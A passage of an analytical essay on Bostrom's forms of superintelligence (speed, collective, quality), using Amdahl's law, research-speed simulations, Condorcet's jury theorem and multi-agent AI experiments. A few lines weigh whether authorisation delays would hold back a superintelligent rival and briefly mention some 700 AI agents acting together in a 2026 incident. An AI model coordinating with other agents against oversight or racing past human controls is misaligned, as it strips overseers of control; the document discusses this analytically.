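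The dog example is weak evidence against Bostrom's emulation, which would start with a human mind and a human education. Human minds have produced a great deal over a thousand years, but millions of people did that work, arguing with one another and collecting new observations. We therefore can't infer from history what one person would achieve in a thousand years alone with a library.

People could still understand a human-like mind that ran faster. They could record its reasoning and play it back at normal speed, as Hutter suggests for machines that are not far beyond us in other respects. But a single day's thought at 10,000 times human speed would take 27 years to watch. Whether some thoughts are beyond a human mind at any speed is a question about the quality of intelligence.

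### Amdahl's law

Most projects mix thinking with other things, such as waiting for deliveries, experiments and other people. The computer architect Gene Amdahl is known for a law, dating from 1967, about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. He was concerned with computers that had many processors, but the law applies to any job done in sequence:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is the speed-up of the whole job. As $s$ grows without limit, $p/s$ shrinks to zero and $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)$. So infinitely fast thought would make a project ten times faster if thinking took 90 percent of the original time, and a hundred times faster if it took 99 percent.

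| Share of the time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but this overlooks the time spent waiting for pages to load. If waiting takes up one minute in every ten of the search at normal speed, the person would find the fact only about 5.3 times faster.

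Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who thinks that intelligence has too many dimensions for one scale, makes the same point without the formula. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the reading-group series, he holds that faster thought can't speed up progress all that much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. Amdahl's law supports his reason, but the size of the gain depends on $p$. A field in which people spend half their time waiting could go at most twice as fast, while one that is 99 percent thought could do a century's work in a year. Believers and sceptics can therefore both accept the law and still disagree about how much faster thought would speed up progress.

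The table also shows that when the slow part of a project is large, a modest increase in thinking speed brings much of the available gain. A project that is 90 percent thinking gets most of its possible speed-up once thought is a hundred times faster, so Bostrom's further factor of ten thousand adds little.

### What the slow part consists of

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was optimistic about what AI could achieve but took seriously the limits on how fast it could happen. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking what else it needs and which of those things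 run short when intelligence is plentiful. He named five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints and the laws of physics.

He also expects AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, far below Bostrom's figures. At those speeds, a project that is 90 percent thinking would go about 5 to 9 times faster.

Drug development faces several of these limits at once. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, gives typical durations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Chemists need days or weeks to make a candidate molecule, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. The effects of long-term use may take decades to appear. This pace depends mostly on how quickly cells and patients respond. But trials also wait for approvals and volunteers,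 and people could change the arrangements that cause those delays.

Missing data is a different kind of obstacle, because more thinking cannot overcome it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk also argues that Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein, did not discover relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to find the expected effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light.

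Two of these four things are observations, and a faster Archimedes would still have had to wait for them. The other two, notation and calculus, are products of thought, and given a thousand subjective years he might well have invented both, along with much of later mathematics. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception to his argument, but it is a large one, because much of science and engineering could not advance until the right mathematics existed.

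### Ways round the waiting

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, with 900 days of thinking and twenty experiments of five days each, run one after another. Infinitely fast thought would cut it to the 100 days of experiments, a tenfold gain. Under Amdahl's law, those 100 days are fixed, but anyone with a great deal of thinking time would try to shorten them, and there are several ways to do so.

*Better-chosen experiments.* If careful thought shows that five of the twenty experiments are enough to settle the matter, the project takes 25 days and the gain rises to fortyfold. Genewein and colleagues list better hypotheses and fewer experiments among the ways AI might offset the rising difficulty of research.

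If a laboratory can run all twenty experiments at once, the project takes five days, a two-hundredfold speedup. This requires twenty sets of equipment and experiments that don't depend on one another's results. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel produces more results per month but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner. He is right that a ten-year study of side effects takes ten years however many studies run beside it, but a project made up of many short tests could still gain a great deal.

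A computer simulation may replace a physical experiment. Vinge expected fast minds to gain their advantage this way. Simulation works where scientists already know the underlying rules and have enough computing power. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone could simulate new organisms or complex weather systems precisely enough over long periods. They add that even purely digital researchers would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results, though this would hold them back less when the experiments run in software.

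*Rebuilding the process.* People designed today's projects around slow thinkers. A research group that meets on Mondays to choose its next experiment loses most of a week if the experiment takes an hour. If thinking took almost no time, it would also make sense to use different methods, such as extracting more from old data or running quick, crude measurements that would take humans months to analyze. The share $p$ in Amdahl's formula would then rise, because the new process would involve more thinking and less waiting.

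Each of these replies raises the limit without removing it. In the example, at least one five-day experiment remains unless simulation can replace it. But the gain need not stop at ten, because that figure came from a way of working that nobody would keep.

### A ceiling on the intelligence multiplier

Luuk tried to put numbers on how far better thinking can compress a programme of experiments. His model reduces research to choosing hypotheses and testing them. A fraction $r$ of the available hypotheses would bring progress. With probability $\beta$, the researcher picks the most productive hypothesis on offer, and otherwise picks one at random. Luuk uses $\beta$ as his measure of intelligence. The chance of a useful pick is

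$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

and the *intelligence multiplier*, the factor by which a better researcher shortens the expected wait for the next useful pick, is

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_{\text{high}})}{\pi(\beta_{\text{low}})}$$

For example, an ordinary researcher might have $\beta = 0.1$ and a superintelligent one $\beta = 0.9$. If half of the hypotheses are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 0.55 and 0.95, and the multiplier is 1.7. If only one in twenty is productive, the chances are 0.145 and 0.905, and the multiplier is 6.2. As productive hypotheses become rarer still, the multiplier approaches an upper limit of $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

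The formula assumes that the mix of hypotheses stays the same, but in a real project it changes as researchers work through them. Luuk therefore also simulated whole projects. Each had 100 real hypotheses, whose values depended partly on one another, and most also had decoys that could never bring progress. The researcher could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten hypotheses on which many others depended also needed authorisation, which made their tests take twenty times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk simulated five levels of intelligence in six scenarios, a hundred times each, and measured how long it took to make every possible gain.

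| Scenario | Known at the start | Decoys per real hypothesis | Time, ordinary ($\beta = 0.1$) | Time, superintelligent ($\beta = 0.9$) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, nearly solved | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Digital, nearly solved, with decoys | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, mostly unknown | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorisation | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
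| Physical, mostly unknown | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with authorisation | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the first two rows, the decoys barely affect the superintelligent researcher but make the ordinary one more than four times slower. Luuk thinks this creates a dilemma for people who expect AI to transform the world within days or weeks. He argues that superintelligence has a large advantage only when most hypotheses are wrong, and that in the physical sciences, every test on such problems takes a long time. He accepts that digital problems can be an exception, because in software there are huge numbers of wrong options and tests are quick.

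Authorisation cut the multiplier from 8.6 to 2.8 in the digital scenario, and Luuk concludes that mandatory delays slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true of the ratio, but the completion times also matter for judging whether delays would hold back a fast rival. The delays added about 56 units of time to the ordinary researcher's work and 41 to the superintelligent researcher's. Even with the delays, the superintelligent researcher finished sooner than the ordinary one did without them.

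A ninefold advantage can also matter a great deal. If a test in the physical scenario takes a week, the superintelligent researcher finishes in ten weeks and the ordinary one in about twenty months.

How well the result applies outside the model depends on the model's assumptions, many of which Luuk discusses. The ceiling of nine follows from the two values of $\beta$ he chose. When the comparison is with a much weaker researcher ($\beta = 0.009$), the ceiling is 100, and the multiplier in the physical scenario reached 55. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for human scientists, so we don't know which ceiling applies to them.

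In the model, thinking also takes no time, so a researcher who thought a million times faster but chose no better experiments would gain nothing. The study therefore bears on speed only indirectly, by testing what a fast mind might gain if it used its extra thinking time to choose better experiments.

Luuk calls the fixed duration of a test his strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent an instrument that makes every later test faster. He replies that the instrument would itself need testing, but concedes that the simulation leaves out the time saved afterwards. Each simulated test also gives only a yes or no answer about one hypothesis. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units in the physical scenario, or about nine tests, because every advance needed its own test. An experiment that settled three questions at once would reduce that minimum. Luuk thinks richer results would add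 only a constant factor, but a factor of three on top of nine would be significant.

The study makes a good case that better choices help only up to a limit when tests are slow, separate and sequential. It doesn't show how many such tests a new drug or weapon would need, and Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of actual AI systems.

### What sped up in 2026

Software is a good place to look for early evidence because much of its testing also runs at machine speed. Genewein and colleagues list several feats of 2026 that required the best AI models and large budgets. In one, AI translated the 500,000-line codebase of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. That is more than 35,000 lines a day, or about 25 a minute. This rate may reflect many copies of a model writing code at once, as well as the speed of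 each copy.

A translation of this kind suits a fast worker unusually well. The old version already shows what users need the new one to do, and a computer can compare how the two behave. In Amdahl's terms, $p$ is close to one. Some faults still take a long time to find, because they appear only after people have run the program for months on machines its makers never tried. The makers of a new product also have to learn whether anybody wants it, and finishing the code sooner doesn't make customers decide faster.

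In mathematics, the gain from faster thinking depends heavily on how quickly results can be checked. Genewein and colleagues cite several hundred manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced in one batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. The formalised proofs were both written and checked at machine speed. People still have to check the other manuscripts and judge which results in either group are interesting.

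Genewein and colleagues chose these cases as striking examples. None is a controlled comparison, and they give no figure for how long a team of people would have taken to do the same work. The cases are good evidence of how fast a favourable job can go, but they tell us little about the average job.

A slow final step could do the most harm in computer security. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain more control over it. The AI can do this work at its own pace, but a repair protects a machine only after Linux's maintainers accept it and the machine's owner installs it. An attacker who already has an account and finds the same flaw can use it without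 waiting for either step.

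## Many minds: what copying and cooperation add

If every job could be divided into pieces of any size, a thousand minds at human speed would finish as soon as one mind running a thousand times faster. But many jobs can't be divided that way, and the thousand minds also have to keep one another informed. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. The most likely exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

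Running more copies of an AI may still be easier than making it faster. If effective compute keeps growing as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then for each AI system running today, operators could run more copies in ten years than there are people alive. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

### Why copies might outdo colleagues

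A company can duplicate a trained AI system by copying a file, and the copy starts with the original's skills and memories. By contrast, a hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its best one has to wait more than a decade while somebody trains. An organisation of AI copies could therefore have its best performer in every post, which no human organisation can.

Copies of an AI might also spread new skills faster than people do. When a surgeon finds a better technique, colleagues have to read about it and practise. Copies that pooled their memories, as Bostrom expects, would not have to do either. The AI teams tested so far are made up of *agents*, language models that carry out a task step by step with tools such as a web browser. These teams work more like human ones, because the agents inform one another by writing messages. Experiments on them therefore don't test pooled memory,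 the most ambitious part of Bostrom's argument.

Shared goals might also spare copies the conflicts of human groups, but that depends on the goals. Copies would have nothing to fight over if they all wanted a disease cured, but would be rivals if each wanted money for itself.

Cooperation also takes trust, even when everyone would gain from it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams of its own copies, and rewarded every member for the whole team's results. They then had eight copies play a stag hunt, in which hunting stag brings the largest reward but fails unless at least six players join in, while hunting hare brings a smaller reward for certain. Early in training, 98 percent of the copies chose stag. By the end, only 56 percent did. The copies wrote more about the safety of the guaranteed reward as training went on, but their written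 reasoning did not become more selfish. Copies of one model have a reason to trust each other that strangers lack, since whatever one of them decides, the others will probably decide too. The copies make no use of this in the reasoning that Zarov and colleagues quote.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) likewise reports agents that failed to help one another when helping had no downside for them. But the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 AI agents acted together in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

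### Jobs that divide into parts

Bostrom expects collectives to do best at jobs whose parts can be checked separately, because dividing the work saves time and checking each part keeps one worker's mistake from spoiling everyone else's work.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts and workers get each part right 95 percent of the time. If nobody can test a part until the whole machine is assembled, the chance that everything works is $0.95^{1000}$, which is effectively zero. If each part has its own test, workers redo the faulty ones, and the job takes about 1,053 attempts instead of 1,000.

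A collective that can reliably test its results can also benefit from rare successes. If one copy has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent copies finds it is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996 percent. Mathematics suits this approach because a correct proof is much easier to check than to find. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A military strategy has no such test, because nobody can confirm that half of it is correct before deciding on the rest.

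### Condorcet's jury theorem

When nobody can check an answer, a group can still vote on it. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when voting helps. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out his theorem, an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance $p$ of being right, $p$ is greater than one half, and the votes are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For $n$ voters, the chance is

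$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The probability that a majority vote is right is the sum of the probabilities of every result in which more than half the voters are right. If three judges are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 68 percent of the time, and with 25, about 85 percent.

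With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, ten more than the 51 they need. Chance typically moves the total by about five votes in either direction, so it rarely falls below 51.

The theorem shows how a crowd of mediocre judges could reach excellent verdicts by majority vote. But if each judge is wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of a group of 101 would be right about 2 percent of the time.

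### When everyone makes the same mistake

Copies of one system learned from the same data and tend to go wrong in the same places, which violates the assumption of independence. A standard formula gives the number of independent voters to which a correlated group is equivalent:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two members, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from comparing how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question when errors are independent and when they are correlated. If they are independent, the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but correlated errors keep it above a fixed minimum, however large $n$ is.

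With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies count as $1000/(1 + 999 \times 0.2)$, or about five independent judges. A million copies would still count as about five, because the formula cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. If each copy is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of five independent judges would be right 68 percent of the time, whereas a vote of a thousand independent judges would be practically certain to be right.

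The effective size is only a rough guide to accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how the copies share mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 71 percent chance of being right on 80 percent of questions, but a shared blind spot cuts this to 16 percent on the other 20 percent. The average is still 60 percent and the correlation is still about 0.2. But the majority of a thousand copies is now right on almost all the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all the others, so it is right about 80 percent of the time, not 68. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as such a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which its members are more often wrong than right.

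In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

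By the same measure, human annotators counted as 5.79 independent judges. The comparison may favor the human annotators, because the test defines the correct answer as the majority opinion of people like them. But the nine models came from competing companies, so copies of a single model would probably share even more of their mistakes.

Agreement within a group whose members' judgments are correlated is also weaker evidence than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. All 14 were wrong in about five cases in 100 million when they judged independently, but in about 1.5 percent of cases when a strong common influence affected them.

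Operators can reduce the correlation by giving copies different information, tools or instructions. Whether this helps enough has to be measured. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how to estimate from a small trial whether more agents will keep adding independent evidence or whether that evidence has already reached a ceiling.

### The cost of keeping everyone informed

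A group of $n$ members who all talk to each other has $n(n-1)/2$ channels of communication. Eight people have 28 channels, a hundred have 4,950, and a thousand have 499,500. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and everyone has more people to consult.

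Organisations avoid most of these channels by arranging people in a tree, where each person reports to a manager, who reports to another manager. A thousand people in such a tree need only 999 links. Zarov and colleagues assume that each channel takes a fixed share $c$ of a member's time. If everyone talks to everyone, each member spends $c(n-1)$ of their time coordinating, so at 1 percent per channel a group of 101 would do nothing else. In a tree the average is $2c(n-1)/n$, which stays below 2 percent however large the group becomes. A manager may still have too many people to deal with, and the summaries passed up the tree leave out details that somebody further up might have needed.

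The teams in their experiment moved towards such trees without being told to. Each had a chief executive, a copy of the model that could hire up to eight other copies as specialists. Coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight, an increase that fits a tree much better than a fully connected group. During training on software projects, "lead" engineers rose from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent. The economist Roy Radner's model of organisations predicts that such managers will mainly summarise other people's work for the level above. These leads instead did more of the building than the other specialists, some of whom tested and reviewed the result.

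Better organisation cannot help with steps that have to happen in sequence. These steps limit a large team for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits a fast mind. Splitting a chain of reasoning among workers can make it slower, because each worker has to understand the previous worker's conclusions before continuing.

### Companies, sciences and small groups

Nobody could design and build an airliner alone, since one lifetime is too short to learn all the necessary trades. In 2015, two teams at CERN published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. Such groups can also outlive their members and store more knowledge than any one member could remember.

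Organizations are often slow, however. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief taking chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react as fast as anyone protecting their own gum, but the company adds no new thinking at that moment. People did that thinking earlier, over the months or years they spent working out its procedures. Decisions that involve several departments have to wait for meetings, and employees may withhold bad news or put their own careers first.

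Scientific fields also have limited attention. In the comments on the guide, one participant argued that the researchers in a field can together read only a limited number of papers, and that they mostly read what others already cite. The number of widely read authors therefore grows much more slowly than the field. AI agents that had to read each other's reports would face the same limit.

Psychologists disagree about whether some groups are generally more intelligent than others, as some individuals seem to be. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation. This factor was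 only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions in people's eyes and split speaking turns more evenly.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) got a very different result in three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and turn-taking had no effect. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others responded in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how a group works together matters more than its members' skill. The larger sample favours a general factor, but many of the same researchers produced both the original finding and its main defence.

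The dispute matters for superintelligence because organisation may or may not make up for the limits of individual members. Teaching existing minds to cooperate could achieve a great deal if Woolley is right, but if Bates and Gupta are right, a group of mediocre minds mostly stays mediocre, and a builder would do better to improve each mind.

Companies are an awkward precedent for both sceptics and believers. They have outperformed individuals for centuries without taking over the world, although one of them, the East India Company, did come to rule much of India. This record does not show that a superintelligence would be equally limited, because a company cannot copy its best engineer, and its employees think at human speed and may refuse to carry out a harmful order. Nor does the success of companies prove that more minds bring more power, since much of a company's power comes from capital,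 machinery and legal rights. Even the largest companies fall short of what Bostrom means by a collective superintelligence.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can use teams of AI agents to vary the number of minds while keeping the minds themselves the same. But five agents usually do far more computation than one, so a team may win only because it made more attempts, rather than because its agents cooperated. *PACE* (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in which a team scores ten points higher than a single agent but uses 7.2 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process).

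Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave single agents and teams the same total reasoning budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents had no contact and a final step only joined their answers. The other three had a coordinator direct the agents, had the agents debate as equals, or combined both methods. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, team and task.

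| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best teams raised success at financial analysis from 35 to 63 percent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent.

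Financial analysis was easy to divide among agents. One could study news about regulation, another a company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step changed what was possible next. A single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object. Teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. They spent much of their budget exchanging messages.

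Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This was their most robust pattern, and it implies that teams become less useful for a given task as the individual models improve. The results for software repairs and command-line work come from 20 tasks each, with margins of error of about 20 percentage points. The models tested are also more than a year old.

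Communication grew quickly with team size. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, and Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for its own thinking. Kim and colleagues suggest that models able to share their internal states directly might avoid much of this overhead.

Other comparisons that gave teams and single agents equal computation have also found no advantage for teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts. Its explanation draws on a theorem from information theory that passing a message along can lose information about its source but never add any. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team with a planner, a worker and a critic had no statistically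 significant advantage over a single agent. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

In most of these experiments, the models had no special training in teamwork. Zarov and colleagues gave models that training, then compared teams of up to eight specialists with three alternatives: one agent working normally, one agent required to use as many tokens as the team, and eight agents working separately, with another copy choosing the best of their answers.

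| Task | One agent | Team | One agent, same tokens as the team | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Research reports | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Finding facts | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Hard software repairs | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

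The team did best on professional work, which it could divide among its members. Separate agents did better at finding facts, because one of the eight often succeeded and the selector could recognise the right answer. The full team did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming in the table, although a team of two did much better on the software repairs, at 35.3 percent.

On the tests where the team beat the single agent, the single agent made up about four fifths of the difference when it was given the same number of tokens as the team had, so most of the team's advantage came from extra computation. But the single agent took an estimated three times as long, assuming that every agent processes tokens at the same speed. A collective can therefore finish much sooner even when its work is only slightly better.

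Training mattered too. On 12 of 16 tests, two other models did worse in the same eight-specialist arrangement than they did alone. Zarov and colleagues caution that this may be because those models were unfamiliar with the software that runs the teams.

Larger groups have produced mixed results. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), increasing a group from 64 to 256 agents made no significant difference to the quality of its work, and about 45 percent of the agents in the larger group chose to do nothing. The average quality score was already 0.96 with 64 agents, so the extra agents had little room to improve it.

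Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, chose much harder work. Their agents had six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch, with access to a running copy but not to its code or the internet. They had no manager. Each agent announced which part it would take, tested its work and merged it into a shared version. On the five hardest programs in a standard set, the share of tests that the result passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. For one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the researchers went up to 1,024 agents:

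| Agents | Tests passed (pandoc) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% |

The last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points, and even a thousand agents failed nearly half the tests. Zhan and colleagues held time fixed but not computation. The largest team used hundreds of times as much computation as the single agent, so the results don't show that a thousand agents use computation efficiently. But for someone with a six-hour deadline and plenty of hardware, it matters more that a thousand agents passed 55 percent of the tests while a single agent passed 34 percent.

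## Quality: whether there are thoughts humans cannot reach

A single, more capable agent might have rebuilt more of pandoc than the thousand agents did, and Bostrom calls that kind of improvement quality. It is the hardest of his three forms to define, and some people doubt that it is anything more than extra speed and memory.

### Bostrom's two analogies

Bostrom supports the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and most people with those who lack a single mental capacity but keep the rest. People with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognise or hum a simple tune, though they may speak and reason as well as anyone. Some autistic people find social situations hard to read but do very well at other things. Bostrom infers that the brain handles such work with specialised circuits, and that general intelligence can't fully take over when a circuit is missing. If so, there may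 be other useful circuits that no human has.

Bostrom uses vision to suggest what it might be like to have a mental faculty that humans lack. Turning the flat images on our retinas into a three-dimensional scene takes a huge amount of computation, yet it feels effortless, while a textbook geometry problem feels hard. A mind with comparable machinery for engineering might notice a weak joint in the plans for a bridge as easily as we notice a cup about to fall off a table.

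The second comparison shows that people can lose an ability by losing part of the brain's machinery, but not that adding a new part would create a new ability. People also find ways around a deficit. Someone with amusia can identify a song with a phone app, though the app won't help them sing in tune. A missing capacity therefore matters most in tasks that need quick, fluent responses, and least where slow reasoning or a tool can produce the same answer.

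Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, interprets both comparisons as differences in learning. A chimpanzee can watch the same events as a person and fail to work out which actions would succeed. On this reading, a higher-quality mind is one that learns more from the same experience, which researchers can at least measure.

### Better brains or accumulated culture

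The gap between humans and other animals is large. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris holds that animals will never match human introspection and abstraction, or understand irony or complex numbers. Bostrom's argument also needs an explanation of what produced the gap, because the cause determines whether a similar gap could arise above the human level.

One view is that fairly small changes in the brain made humans more capable than other apes. Our brains are about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. Sotala reports two inferences that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew from the evolutionary record in 2013. The first is that evolution must also have found better ways of using neurons, because natural selection can change brain size quickly, and humans would have evolved from apes much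 faster if size were all that mattered. The second is that evolution can't have needed exponentially larger brains for each step up in ability, because the brain grew only about fourfold.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) discusses Bostrom's view, which follows Yudkowsky's, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. On this view, a modest redesign could take a machine straight past the whole human range. The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks the human range is surprisingly wide. If he is right, a machine might take longer to pass through it, which would give people more warning.

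The rival view is that culture explains most of the human advantage over other primates. Vinding accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks, but notes that chimpanzees reportedly do better on some tests of working memory and in some video games with complex mazes. He names symbolic language and cumulative technology as the main differences between the species. *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that the ability to exchange complex ideas and pass them down the generations would probably have given humans a very large advantage even if they were otherwise no more intelligent than other primates.

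Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2007. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying somebody's solution to a problem and following a person's gaze.

| Share of answers correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
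|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children were ahead only on the social tasks. If humans were simply cleverer all round, they should have led on the physical tasks too, so the result fits the theory that humans evolved a special talent for learning from one another. The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair, because the children had a human tester and a parent with them, while the apes had to read the signals of a different species. That would exaggerate the social gap, but it can't easily explain why the children had no lead over chimpanzees on the physical tasks. The children's age matters more here, because adults are far better than apes at physical reasoning, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of that later growth comes from brain development and how much from teaching.

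The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human abilities depend heavily on knowledge accumulated over generations. Some of his evidence comes from explorers who lacked local knowledge. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, the home of the Yandruwandha people. They began making flour from nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional method makes it safe. Burke and Wills died, while King joined the Yandruwandha and survived. The explorers had normal intelligence, but they did not work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

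Henrich also argues that the size of a population affects how much it knows. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago, and the archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians later gave up bone tools and fishing. Henrich thinks this happened because pupils usually copy imperfectly, so a small population loses complicated skills faster than the few pupils who surpass their teachers can restore them. Some archaeologists think instead that the Tasmanians abandoned tools they no longer needed.

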